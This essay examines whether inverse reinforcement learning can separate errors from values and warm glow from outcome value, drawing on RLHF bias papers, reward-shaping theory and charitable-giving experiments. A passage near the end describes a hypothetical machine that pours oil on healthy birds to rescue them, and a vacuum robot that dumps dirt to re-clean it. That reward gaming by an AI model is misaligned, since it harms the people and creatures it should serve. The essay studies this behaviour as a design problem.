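*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a person who repeatedly chooses between gambling machines. Suppose one machine pays out half the time, and the player notices every win but mistakes a fifth of the losses for wins. The player then perceives a machine that pays out 60 percent of the time, and behaves exactly like an unbiased player whose machine really pays out that often. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can never do better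 than chance at telling which player is biased. A shopper who always imagines a couple of thousand birds, whatever number the questionnaire gives, poses a similar problem, because someone who values any number of birds equally (a flat V(n)) could give the same answers.

An observer can sometimes tell a biased person from an unbiased one by changing what the person experiences. If the observer makes one machine lose many times in a row, an unbiased player abandons it, while a player with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against an existing belief, keeps playing. This test can fail when the bias is fixed. A player who sometimes misses a win but never misreads a loss sees the same run of losses as an unbiased player and reacts the same way. The intervention therefore has to target the suspected error. In the bird survey, that might mean showing people several numbers at once or checking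 what they think the nets will do.

Another approach is to give suspect answers less weight. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, name scope insensitivity among the biases that can distort the comparisons used to train reward models. They put a factor β in front of the gap between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

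When β is low, a choice is weak evidence about the scores. A language model judge estimates how likely it is that bias influenced the choice, and β falls towards 0 as this estimate rises. Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to provoke cognitive biases, using simulated annotators who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. The trained model gave the correct answer 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 42.4 percent before training. Models trained with the same β for every comparison were correct about 1.7 percent of the time, whether β was 0.1 or 1.

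For some kinds of bias, the judge systematically picked the wrong answer as the biased one, and the researchers needed 20 labelled examples of each kind to find these cases and reverse its verdicts. These labels are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, since they specify which answers count as errors. Where the judge still performed close to chance, training with its estimates improved accuracy by no more than one percentage point.

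Every question in these tests had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct. A judge that sees one shopper's offer of $80 for 200,000 birds has no such answer to compare it with. If the judge labeled all the bird answers as biased, the learner would ignore them and rely on its prior, as it does under the attitude model.

### Whether scope insensitivity is an error or a value

People who defend the flat answers point out that no single shopper made a mistake, since $80 is not a wrong answer for either 2,000 birds or 200,000. Expected utility theory also allows a person to want some birds saved and care very little about any beyond that. On this view, calling scope insensitivity a bias assumes that value should grow with the number of birds, which is a moral claim.

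They add that proportional answers soon become absurd, because $80 for 2,000 birds implies $8 million for 200 million. This point is weaker because it treats willingness to pay as if it were V(n). People run out of money long before they reach $8 million, so their offers must level off even if they value every bird equally.

Critics question whether anyone really holds the values that the flat curve describes. The means at each end imply that people would pay 4 cents a bird for the first 2,000 and about 0.004 cents a bird for the next 198,000. Someone with the fitted V(n) would pay $78 to save the first 2,000 birds, but only about $1.13 to save another 2,000 if a stranger had already saved the first batch. Critics find this hard to accept because a bird in an oil pond suffers just as much whether or not someone has rescued other birds.

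Someone who applies the same V(n) to the running total cannot be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off, although some critics also claim that a person with such values could be. They would pay $78 for the first batch of 2,000 and less for each further batch, and 100 batches would cost them about $86 altogether. Someone who instead paid about $80 for every batch could end up worse off, repeating the error of the planner who valued a hundred small projects separately. Asking people about successive batches could therefore reveal an inconsistency that the original survey could not, although repeated offers of $80 might also come from a fresh warm glow each time.

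### Evidence from reflection, consistency and explicit statements

A learner built on the defenders' view can use the answers unchanged, because that view assumes people have the final say about their own values, even the first time they are asked. The best additional evidence for it would be people offering the same sum for each of the three numbers after seeing and understanding them all. In the studies of several quantities described earlier, people generally offered more for larger programmes, though less than in proportion.

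Those who think the answers contain errors would have the learner rely on what people endorse after reflection. *Proportion Dominance* (Bartels, 2006) asked participants to compare saving 225 lives out of 300 with saving 230 out of 920. Their preferences depended on the percentage saved as well as the number of lives. In two of the paper's studies, most participants agreed on reflection that it is wrong to save fewer people in order to save a higher percentage. This finding is relevant to the Atlanta questionnaire, which also gave percentages.

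It supports only part of the case for error. Anyone whose V(n) rises at all, even as slowly as n^0.02, should prefer 230 lives to 225. But a person can agree that more lives are better without thinking that 200,000 birds are worth a hundred times as much as 2,000. To learn the shape of V(n), a researcher would have to show people all the numbers, point out what their answers imply about the value of each bird, and let them revise their answers.

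The learner would then be assuming that a considered judgment counts for more than a first reaction. Many people would accept this, but the considered judgment may depend on which arguments a person hears. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Slovic and Tversky argued with participants about the rational choice between gambles, and some of them changed their minds. A person who hears only that every bird matters equally may revise their answer upwards, while one who hears only that 200,000 birds are a small part of the population may not change it. Presenting both arguments, in varying order, would show which conclusions people keep.

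Consistency between a person's values is another kind of evidence. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, de Font-Reaulx (2025) argues that a machine can infer some of a person's values from others. For example, someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine prevents it will also value being vaccinated. He proposes that an outcome's value to a person is its value for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things they care about.

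For the birds, this suggests asking why a person wants to save them. If the reason is that each bird can suffer, V(n) should grow roughly in proportion to n. If the person mainly wants the region to keep its waterfowl, V(n) could be almost flat up to 200,000, since losing 2 percent of the population wouldn't endanger the rest. It could then rise steeply at much larger numbers. This inference assumes that people's values fit together rationally, which is part of the dispute. It also can't determine how much people value something for its own sake.

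Consistency over time is a poorer guide to whether an answer is accurate. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many of the judgments used to train language models don't express real preferences. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful changed for 18.6 percent of prompts. Removing inconsistent annotators would probably not correct for scope insensitivity, because someone who offers $80 to save any number of birds may give that answer every time.

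The learner could also ask people whether the number of birds influenced their answer, and whether it should have. But people's reports of what influenced them are unreliable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but they gave other reasons for their choice and nobody mentioned position. A shopper may be equally unaware that a picture of one oiled bird determined their answer of $80.

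A person can say whether the number of birds should matter without knowing what caused their first answer. Someone who says that every bird counts equally gives the learner direct evidence about the shape of V(n), which a single dollar figure can't provide. If the same person still offers $80 for any number of birds, the learner has to decide whether to trust the stated principle or the dollar amounts.

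## Can inverse reinforcement learning tell the act of helping from its outcome?

Suppose a learner has the right observation model, so it never mistakes an error for a value, and it sees every gift a person makes to charity over many years. It may still be unable to tell whether the person values the act of giving or what the gifts achieve. The two usually occur together, since giving another dollar also adds a dollar to the cause.

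### A donor with two motives

The problem becomes precise when each motive in Andreoni's theory has its own term. A donor has an amount of money m and gives g of it to a cause, to which other people give B. The donor's wellbeing is

U = u(m − g) + a × V(B + g) + w × h(g).

The first term is the value of the money the donor keeps. V is the outcome value of everything the cause receives, and h is the warm glow from giving g. The weights a and w set the strength of each motive, so w is 0 for a pure altruist and a is 0 for someone who gives only for the warm glow. The donor chooses the gift that makes U largest.

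Now suppose that B never changes while the learner is watching. Write G for the total, B + g, and define a new outcome value:

V*(G) = a × V(G) + w × h(G − B).

Because G − B is the donor's own gift, the following holds for every possible g:

u(m − g) + V*(B + g) = u(m − g) + a × V(B + g) + w × h(g).

The left side describes a person with no warm glow, and the right side describes the original donor. Both people rank all possible gifts in the same order, so they make the same choice however much money they have. As long as B stays fixed, we can't tell them apart by collecting more observations. We can also do the reverse and add a × V(B + g) to the warm glow, which describes a donor who doesn't care about the outcome.

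The bird survey has the same structure. Respondents could express a value for the birds only by agreeing to pay, so moving a fixed $78.56 for agreeing into V(n) doesn't change any answer. The outcome value then jumps at the first bird and hardly rises after that.

### Two donors who both give $11

A worked example makes this concrete. Let u, V and h all be natural logarithms:

U = ln(m − g) + a ln(B + g) + w ln g.

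The best gift is the one at which the last dollar given is worth as much as the last dollar kept:

1/(m − g) = a/(B + g) + w/g.

Suppose a donor has m = $46 and the cause has B = $4 before the donor gives. A gift of $11 leaves the donor with $35 and the cause with $15. A pure altruist with a = 3/7 gives this amount because (3/7)/15 = 1/35. A pure warm-glow giver with w = 11/35 also gives $11, because (11/35)/11 = 1/35. A donor with half of each weight (a = 3/14 and w = 11/70) gives $11 too.

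Next, $6 moves from the donor's budget to the gifts from others, so the donor has m = $40 and others give B = $10. The altruist still wants the cause to have $15, so she gives $5. The warm-glow giver ignores the other gifts and gives the same share of a smaller budget.

| Donor | a | w | Gift when m = $46, B = $4 | Gift when m = $40, B = $10 | Cause then receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure altruist | 3/7 | 0 | $11 | $5 | $15 |
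| Half of each | 3/14 | 11/70 | $11 | $8.07 | $18.07 |
| Pure warm glow | 0 | 11/35 | $11 | $9.57 | $19.57 |

Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie (2017), in *Why Do People Give?*, used these two budgets in an experiment with real donations.

A learner that had seen the warm-glow giver only when B was $4 could conclude that the giver was an altruist with the outcome value (11/35) ln(G − 4). That account fits every gift perfectly while B stays at $4. For the second budget, it predicts a gift of $5, but the person gives $9.57.

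Giving the donors more money would also distinguish the altruist from the warm-glow giver in the table. With m = $100 and B = $4, the altruist gives $27.20 and the warm-glow giver $23.91. But this works only because we assume that V and h are both logarithms. The imaginary altruist with the outcome value (11/35) ln(G − 4) would also give $23.91.

Economists call such responses crowd-out, the fall in a person's own giving when others give more to the same cause. In the example, when others give $6 more at the donor's expense, the altruist gives $6 less, which is complete crowd-out, and the warm-glow giver gives $1.43 less, which is 24 percent of the $6.

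As Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues show, a single crowd-out figure is compatible with infinitely many mixtures of the two motives. Their weights on own money, outcome and warm glow add up to 1. For a donor with $40 when others give $10, each of these mixtures produces crowd-out of 80 percent:

| Own money | Outcome | Warm glow | Implied gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.01 | about $5 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | about $16 |
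| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 | about $27 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 | $32 |

The last column, which follows from the same formula, shows that the size of the gift would help a learner choose between the mixtures. Measuring crowd-out again at a higher B would also help. As others give more, another dollar achieves less while the glow from giving it stays the same, so a donor with both motives responds less and less to other people's gifts. Both methods depend on assumptions about the shapes of V and h. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues concede that without any such assumptions, the theory makes almost no testable predictions.

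### Changes that can separate the terms

Under a matching scheme, the cause gains more than the donor gives. If a sponsor adds k dollars to each dollar given, the cause receives B + (1 + k)g, while the warm glow still depends on g. With a one-to-one match and the first budget, the altruist in the example raises the gift from $11 to $12.40, while the warm-glow giver still gives $11.

The imaginary altruist with the outcome value (11/35) ln(G − 4) also stays at $11. *Impure Impact Giving* (Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2018) describes the same puzzle in data on real matches. A donor who writes the same cheque with and without a match may care only about the cheque, or may care about what the charity receives and buy exactly twice as much when the match halves the price.

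They propose comparing a match with a tax rebate. A one-to-one match and a 50 percent rebate both let a donor provide a dollar to charity for 50 cents. The rebate also halves the price of warm glow, because the donor writes a one-dollar cheque and gets half of it back. The match doesn't, because a donor who spends 50 cents has written a cheque for only 50 cents. In a simple version of their model, the two responses are related by

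e_match = −1 + (1 − γ)(1 + e_rebate).

Each e is the percentage change in what the charity receives when the price of giving rises by 1 percent, and γ is the share of weight on warm glow as opposed to the gift's impact. The responses to the match and the rebate are equal if γ is 0, and the response to the match is −1 if γ is 1. The comparison can't identify γ when the response to the rebate is −1, because the formula then gives a match response of −1 for every γ.

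Hungerman and Ottoni-Wilhelm applied this idea to donations to a university in Indiana, where a sponsor temporarily matched gifts from one graduating class and state residents could claim a 50 percent tax credit. They estimated responses of about −1.2 to the match and −0.2 to the credit, and rejected both pure warm glow and pure concern for impact. The simple formula can't produce this pair because it allows only match responses between −1 and −0.2. Their conclusion relies on a more general model, in which warm glow also changes how donors respond to the sponsor's money.

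Matches can also influence donors in ways unrelated to price. For *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, Karlan and List wrote to more than 50,000 previous donors to a charity. Offering a match raised donations, but matches of two or three dollars per dollar given raised them no more than a one-to-one match did. Perhaps people took a sponsor's support as a sign that the charity was good.

The difficulty is more basic if the glow depends on the impact a donor causes rather than the sum given. *A theory of impact philanthropy* (Duncan, 2004) describes donors who want to "make a difference" personally, and who may therefore find giving less fulfilling when others contribute. Their satisfaction differs from warm glow in the strict sense because it depends on what the gift achieves, and from outcome value because a stranger's gift doesn't provide it. If the glow is h((1 + k)g), it depends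 only on how much the total exceeds B, so it fits into V* at every match rate and varying the match can't reveal it.

Another test uses gifts that may not reach the cause. Suppose donors maximize expected value, and the money always leaves their accounts but reaches the cause only half the time. The altruist's gift then falls from $11 to $4.82, while the warm-glow giver still gives $11. If the money never arrives, the altruist gives nothing.

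Warm glow may depend on believing that the gift helps. A donor who knows the money will be lost has little reason to feel good about sending it, while one who doesn't know will choose as if it will arrive, so we learn nothing new from the choice. And if the glow comes only when the gift arrives, as it might for Duncan's donors, it again fits into V*.

Help from other people separated the donors in the first table, but it doesn't work if each dollar given brings the same glow. If g/70 replaces w ln g in the example and a is 3/14, the donor gives $11 with the first budget and $5 with the second, exactly like the pure altruist, although half the value of giving the last dollar comes from warm glow. This happens because the gift equals the total minus B, so the glow splits into a part that depends on the total and a part the donor can't influence. A one-to-one match would distinguish this donor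 from someone who got the same value from the outcome alone. With the first budget, this donor would give about $12 and the other would give about $20.

The most direct test is Bishop's thought experiment in which the donor can pay to have someone else give. But arranging for someone else to give is also a way of helping, and may bring a warm glow.

The table shows which changes can separate the terms when V can have any shape. It assumes that each change happens on its own and, in the last row, that arranging for someone else to help brings no warm glow.

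| What changes | Fixed glow for any gift | Same glow per dollar given | Same glow per dollar of impact | Glow that levels off as impact grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donor's own money | No | No | No | No |
| Other people's gifts | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Match rate | No | Yes | No | No |
| Chance that the gift arrives | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Donor decides whether someone else helps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

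### Moving reward between steps and end states

In IRL, outcome value is a reward on states and warm glow is a reward on the agent's own actions. This division depends on how the analyst describes the states. If a state records that the agent paid for the nets, a reward on that state can represent warm glow. We assume from here on that states describe the birds and the money but not who helped.

IRL also has to deal with behaviour that unfolds over several steps, which creates another way for the two kinds of reward to change places. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied "reward shaping", in which a designer adds rewards to guide a machine towards a goal. They showed that one kind of addition never changes which behaviour is best. The designer chooses a number Φ for each state, called its potential. A move from state s to state s′ then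 earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. When γ is 1, the agent loses whatever it gained by entering a state when it leaves that state, so only the potentials of the first and last states affect the total. If every last state has a potential of 0, all courses of action from the same starting point gain or lose the same amount.

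In a hypothetical example, a volunteer carries an oiled bird from a pond to a washing station, then washes and releases it. Only the release has value, and it is worth 10 points. If the station is given a potential of 10 and every other state 0, carrying the bird there earns 10 points and releasing it earns 10 − 10 = 0, so all the reward has moved from the outcome to a helping step. Taking the bird back to the pond loses 10 points, and so does abandoning it at the station, because the potential must return to 0 when the task ends.

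The table compares these reward functions with a real warm glow of 10 points for carrying a bird, ignoring effort:

| What the volunteer does | Reward for release only | Same reward, shaped | Warm glow for carrying only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the bird in the pond | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carries and releases it | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Carries it, then abandons it | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Carries it, puts it back, carries it again and releases it | 10 | 10 | 20 |

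The first two reward functions agree in every row, so no behaviour can distinguish them. The warm-glow reward differs from them only when the volunteer abandons a bird or moves it back and forth. Demonstrations by volunteers who release every bird they carry therefore can't rule out the warm-glow reward.

An agent that pursued only the warm glow would have a reason to keep putting birds back in the oil so that it could rescue them again. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite a textbook example of the same fault, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for cleaning up dirt dumps it out and cleans it up again. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known faults in reward shaping to added rewards that are not potential-based. They also prove that only potential-based additions are safe in every environment.

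Shaping explains why a constant glow per dollar was so hard to detect. A gift of g dollars raises the total from B to B + g, so a glow of w dollars per dollar given comes to w(B + g) − wB, which is the change in a potential equal to w times the total. An analyst can therefore move the glow from the act to the end state.

The ambiguity is wider still if the learner sees only one environment, meaning one set of rules for what each action leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that people choose better actions more often but not always, following the same kind of rule as a reward model. They also assume that the learner knows π(action | s), the exact probability of each action in each state s. Even so, an analyst can pick any function v of the states and construct a reward function that explains the behaviour perfectly:

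r(s, action) = λ ln π(action | s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state).

λ measures how noisy the choices are. With 10 states and 3 actions, the reward function has 30 numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the behaviour supplies only 20 independent numbers, which leaves 10 free. The behaviour shows an action's overall worth, but not how much of it comes immediately and how much comes from the state the action leads to.

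### Watching the same person in several environments

A second environment can remove this ambiguity. Suppose someone passes a pond with an oiled bird in it and either helps or walks on. Helping gives them a warm glow worth w and has probability q of saving the bird, which they value at V. Under the usual rule for noisy choices, they help with probability σ(w + qV), where σ is the logistic function.

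If help always works and the person helps 88 percent of the time, then w + V = 2. Many values of w and V add up to 2, but they predict different behaviour at a pond where help works only half the time:

| w | V | Helps when help always works | Helps when help works half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 82% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 73% |

If the person helps 82 percent of the time at the second pond, both w and V must be 1.

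Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result. A learner that sees behaviour in two environments can recover the reward for every combination of state and action, up to one added constant, if the environments are "value-distinguishing". To check this, take one function of the states for each environment, v₁ and v₂, and require that

v₁(s) − γ₁ × (average v₁ of the next state) = v₂(s) − γ₂ × (average v₂ of the next state)

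for every state and every action. The environments are value-distinguishing if this forces at least one of the functions to be constant. They can differ in what actions lead to or in how much the person discounts the future. A more impatient person, for example, would give more weight to an immediate glow and less to a bird that recovers months later.

This is the most encouraging result for this section's question because it covers rewards on actions, and therefore warm glow. But it requires the person to have the same reward function in both environments, and the learner to know the discount factors, the noise and what each action leads to. If the glow comes only when the bird survives, the average reward for helping is smaller at the second pond, which breaks the first condition. The person would then help 73 percent of the time there, and the learner would wrongly attribute everything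 to outcome value.

Cao and colleagues point out that if the two environments are too similar, small errors in the estimated behaviour can produce large errors in the inferred reward.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned the condition into one a computer can easily check (*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). They arranged the rules of both environments in a matrix with two columns for each state. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) is one less than its number of columns. Two environments were enough in all 100 simulations with randomly generated rules, 18 states and 5 actions.

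However, they also prove that no number of environments is enough if part of the state changes independently of what the person does. Economists call such a variable, like the weather or share prices, exogenous. Other people's gifts, B, are exogenous for most donors. An analyst can add a different constant to the reward for each value of B without changing any of these donors' choices, because they can't influence B.

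We cannot infer from the donor's choices how much the donor values a gift that a stranger makes. This is a serious gap for outcome value, because that information distinguishes caring about the birds from caring about one's own part in saving them. For example, a constant glow per dollar, w × g, differs from w × (B + g) only by wB, which does not depend on the donor's own gift g.

A learner may not need this information if it only has to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues simulated an agent crossing a grid in wind it couldn't control. They didn't recover the full reward function, but after observing experts under four patterns of wind, they could train an agent to behave optimally under any other pattern. Similarly, a learner might predict how much someone will give as other people's gifts vary, without knowing how much that person values those gifts.

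That success doesn't carry over to a machine that can persuade or pay other people to give. The machine has to decide whether a stranger's gift is worth arranging, which depends on the part of the reward that can't be inferred from the donor's behaviour.

Restricting the possible reward functions can make it possible to identify the right one. In a model of business investment that included an exogenous variable, Rolland and colleagues recovered the reward exactly by assuming that it was a weighted sum of three known features. The logarithms in the donor example similarly leave only a and w to estimate. If a donor's warm glow has a different shape, the learner will still find weights, but they may be wrong.

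### Methods that leave warm glow out

Some methods avoid the problem by assuming that people care only about states. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an experimenter who decides what every action leads to and watches a person act optimally in each environment. The experimenter first offers choices between pairs of states, discarding half the candidates each time, until the best and worst states are found. The person then chooses between staying in some other state and taking a gamble between the best and worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the person is indifferent, which gives that state's value, much as the gambles described earlier measured V(n).

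One environment can contain such choices for all the states. With d states and a permitted error of ε, the number of environments needed grows as the logarithm of d/ε. For 1,000 states and an error of about 1 percent, the procedure takes roughly 27 environments: 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to narrow down the odds. The procedure recovers every reward up to a choice of unit and zero point, except when the person is indifferent between all states.

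The method treats actions as if they mattered only for their consequences. An experimenter can decide what each button does, but a person may still prefer to press the one marked "help". The method would then count the warm glow from pressing it as part of the value of the outcome.

Any method with a state-only reward excludes warm glow by assumption. If the person at the first pond helps 88 percent of the time, such a method estimates V as 2, when the true value is 1.

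This assumption can be tested. Cao and colleagues give a set of equations that has a solution only if some reward on states alone explains the behaviour. Data from the first pond alone pass this kind of test, because V = 2 fits them perfectly. Data from both ponds together fail it, because V = 2 predicts that the person will help 73 percent of the time at the second pond, and they actually help 82 percent of the time. A failure shows that the person cares about their actions but doesn't show why. The act of helping also involves effort and embarrassment, so the w that IRL recovers is the warm glow minus both of these.

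### Whose act the reward refers to

Even if a learner estimated w and V correctly, whose helping should count once a machine is acting too would have to be settled before the machine could use them. The person's reward function includes a term for "my helping", but the data can't settle this question because only the person acts in them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that watches someone in the morning. The robot can learn through IRL that the person wants coffee, but it should not end up wanting coffee for itself. They propose that the robot should always aim to maximize the person's reward while it learns what that reward is. In their framework, the reward R(s, human's action, robot's action) takes the two actions as separate inputs, so a designer can attach warm glow to the person's acts, the robot's acts or neither.

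These choices can lead to very different behaviour. Suppose there are 20 birds, 10 of them covered in oil. Each living bird is worth 1 point, and each cleaning is worth half a point in warm glow. A machine can clean all 10 oiled birds without losing any. It could also leave four for the person, who enjoys the work but will lose one. Or it could pour oil on the 10 healthy birds and then clean all 20, in which case two would die.

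| Machine's plan | Birds alive | Score if no one's acts count | Score if the person's acts count | Score if the machine's acts count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean all 10 | 20 | **20** | 20 | 25 |
| Leave four for the person | 19 | 19 | **21** | 22 |
| Oil the healthy birds and clean all 20 | 18 | 18 | 18 | **28** |

A machine that treats the warm glow as its own creates a mess in order to clean it up, like the vacuum robot. A machine that drops the warm-glow term saves the most birds but leaves the person with nothing to do. A machine that attaches the term to the person's acts lets one more bird die so that the person can help, a trade that some people would want and others would find appalling.

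Giving the warm glow to the person doesn't remove the machine's incentive to cause harm either. If the person had time to clean four more birds, the machine could raise its score by pouring oil on four healthy ones. One more bird would die, which would subtract 1 point, but the person's warm glow would add 2. Most people who enjoy helping would not want someone to create victims for them. Their warm glow probably depends on the need being genuine, and a learner that had seen only genuine emergencies could not discover this.

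Watching the person and the machine together could provide some of the missing evidence. Standard IRL assumes that people act as if no machine were present. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' framework, the person knows that the robot is learning and can act to teach it, even if that means giving up some reward. Someone who knows that the machine would save every bird, and still asks to clean a few, shows that they care about taking part in the rescue. If they hand over the work and go home satisfied, the machine has good reason to think that they mainly wanted the birds to live.

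## Studies that have tried to separate the two motives

Economists have measured crowd-out in experiments with real money. They move a few dollars from the donor to the cause and check whether the donor's own gift falls by the same amount, as pure altruism predicts.

Government grants to charities provide a rough version of this test. *An experimental test of the crowding out hypothesis* (Bolton and Katok, 1998) cites field studies in which each dollar of public money reduced private gifts by only 5 to 28 cents. However, a charity may do less fundraising after receiving a grant, and donors may take the grant as a sign that the cause is good. Laboratory experiments avoid both complications.

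### Early crowd-out experiments

In an experiment Andreoni published in 1993, players in groups of three each had seven tokens and chose how many to put into a common fund that benefited everyone. In another version, each player had to put in at least two tokens, as if paying a tax. Complete crowd-out would have lowered voluntary contributions by two tokens. *Impure Altruism in Dictators' Giving* (Korenok, Millner and Razzolini, 2011) reports that they fell by 1.43 tokens, or about 71 percent of the tax.

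Bolton and Katok point out that this could happen without any warm glow. A player's best contribution depends on what the others contribute, and players who care about each other's winnings can settle into any of several stable patterns. With one purely altruistic set of preferences, everyone could contribute three, four or five tokens in either version of the game. The tax could then appear to lower contributions by two tokens, raise them by two or leave them unchanged.

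Bolton and Katok avoided this problem by leaving the decision to one person. A student with $18 could pass money to a student with $2. In another version, the amounts were $15 and $5. A pure altruist who would pass at least $3 in the $18 version should pass exactly $3 less in the $15 version.

Korenok and colleagues report that the average gift fell by 86 cents, or 29 percent of $3, but Bolton and Katok put crowd-out for the same result at 73.7 percent. The lower figure is a share of the full $3, although people who give nothing in the $18 version can't give less in the $15 version. If half the participants want an equal split and the other half keep everything, the average gift falls from $4 to $2.50. That is only half of the $3, even though every participant behaves as a pure altruist would. Bolton and Katok's calculation allows for the people who give nothing, so it is the better guide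 to motives.

The evidence against complete crowd-out was weak, reaching statistical significance only when Bolton and Katok combined two groups of students who had made the $15 decision under slightly different rules. The most common positive gift left both students with $10. Donors who aimed for that split would give $8 in one version and $5 in the other, as pure altruism predicts.

Korenok and colleagues tested the theory on individuals' choices rather than average gifts. They gave 119 people 18 decisions each, varying both students' starting amounts and the cost of passing money. Forty percent of them made choices consistent with preferences about the two final payoffs alone. That rose to 66 percent when the preferences could also depend on the size of the person's own gift. A more flexible theory always fits at least as many people, but most of the remaining inconsistencies were small.

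Other laboratory estimates of crowd-out range from zero to 100 percent. Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues cite an experiment by Eckel, Grossman and Johnston that found both extremes, depending on how the researchers described the tax.

### Books for a child after a fire

As the donor example showed, many mixtures of the two motives can produce the same crowd-out figure. But if donors have both motives, crowd-out should fall as other people give more. This prediction is a good test of Andreoni's theory because he designed it to explain why crowd-out is incomplete, not why it would decline.

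Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues needed a cause where they could control how much everyone else gave. They worked with a Red Cross chapter in Pennsylvania that helped families after house fires but had no money for children's books. They paired each of 85 students with a different child, aged 1 to 12, whose home had burned. A foundation gave a fixed sum for the child's books, and the student could add to it. The students knew that nobody else would provide books.

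Each student made six decisions, and the researchers then drew one at random to carry out:

| Foundation gives | Student has | Total available |
|---|---|---|
| $4 | $40 | $44 |
| $10 | $40 | $50 |
| $28 | $40 | $68 |
| $34 | $40 | $74 |
| $4 | $46 | $50 |
| $28 | $46 | $74 |

In two pairs of rows, both rows have the same total ($50 in one pair, $74 in the other) and differ only in who holds $6 of it. Comparing the student's gifts within each pair measures crowd-out when the foundation gives little and when it gives a lot. Other pairs show how the student's gift changes when the foundation adds $6 and the student's budget stays the same.

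The students were generous, giving $20.82 on average. The estimates below account for students who gave nothing or everything and so could not adjust any further:

| Change | Crowd-out when the foundation gives little | Crowd-out when it gives a lot |
|---|---|---|
| $6 moves from student to foundation | 97% | 82% |
| Foundation adds $6, student's money unchanged | 64% | 42% |

Crowd-out fell in both rows, as the theory predicts, although the evidence is weaker for the top row (p = 0.07) than for the bottom row (p = 0.013). Researchers who measured only the 97 percent crowd-out would have concluded that the students were pure altruists.

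Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues used all six decisions to estimate the weights in a logarithmic formula like the one in the donor example. The average student put a weight of 0.594 on the books the child received, 0.021 on warm glow and 0.385 on their own money. Warm glow made up only about 3 percent of the combined weight on the books and warm glow.

They also estimated weights for 78 of the students individually. By these estimates, 37 were pure altruists, 33 had both motives and 8 gave only for the warm glow. Of the 33 with both motives, only five put more weight on warm glow than on the outcome. A learner that fitted one reward function to the whole group would misjudge the few students who gave mostly for the warm glow.

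The weights depend on the formula's use of logarithms, which fit the data only roughly. For a student with $40 and the average weights, the formula predicts that the gift will fall by about $2.20 when the foundation's contribution rises from $4 to $10. The measured crowd-out of 64 percent implies a fall of about $3.80. A different formula might therefore give the two motives different weights.

The experiment also can't show the effect of scale, because every child received three books and a larger total bought better books for one child instead of helping more children.

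### When one gift is a small part of the total

Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that their estimates may apply to other humanitarian charities but are a poorer guide to gifts to a donor's former university. A large cause raises another problem because one donor's gift hardly changes the total.

Another dollar then matters less to the outcome, and Ottoni-Wilhelm and colleagues estimate that, for a donor with $40, warm glow becomes the only motive for giving a little more once others give about $62. The formula itself implies a more gradual change:

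| Others give | Donor's gift | Fall in the gift if others add $1 | Warm glow's share of the last dollar's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $23.12 | 37 cents | 4% |
| $34 | $12.99 | 29 cents | 11% |
| $100 | $4.17 | 3.5 cents | 47% |
| $1,000 | $2.19 | 0.01 cents | 94% |
| $1,000,000 | $2.07 | almost nothing | more than 99.9% |

The donor has the same preferences in every row and values giving almost entirely for its outcome. But a learner trained only on gifts to the million-dollar cause would find no response to other people's giving, and could easily infer that the donor cared only about warm glow.

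The table assumes that the need stays the same while donations grow. But a bigger cause often serves more people, and a dollar may help the thousandth child as much as the first. The outcome then remains a strong motive for a donor who values each child equally, however large the cause is, but weakens as in the table for a donor whose V(n) is nearly flat. Interpreting gifts to large causes would therefore require V(n), which the learner is supposed to infer from those same gifts.

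A donor for whom every dollar achieves the same amount could look like a warm-glow giver, because neither would react to other people's gifts. But if this donor gave only for the outcomes, they would also give every extra dollar of income to the cause, which few people do.

In an experiment by Crumpler and Grossman, which Korenok and colleagues cite, the charity received a preset amount whatever the participant did. As in one of Bishop's thought experiments, each dollar a participant gave replaced a dollar from someone else, here the experimenters. Participants still gave 20 percent of their money. According to the formula, the average student in the book experiment would give about 5 percent under these conditions. Warm glow may therefore be stronger for other causes or in other people, although some of Crumpler and Grossman's participants may have wanted to save the experimenters money.

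### Changing what donors think about

The wording of an appeal can also shift the balance between the motives. In *The Price of Warm Glow*, Lilley and Slonim (2013) let participants divide both money and working time between themselves and a charity. Participants did the same work, preparing letters, whether for the charity or for a private business that paid them.

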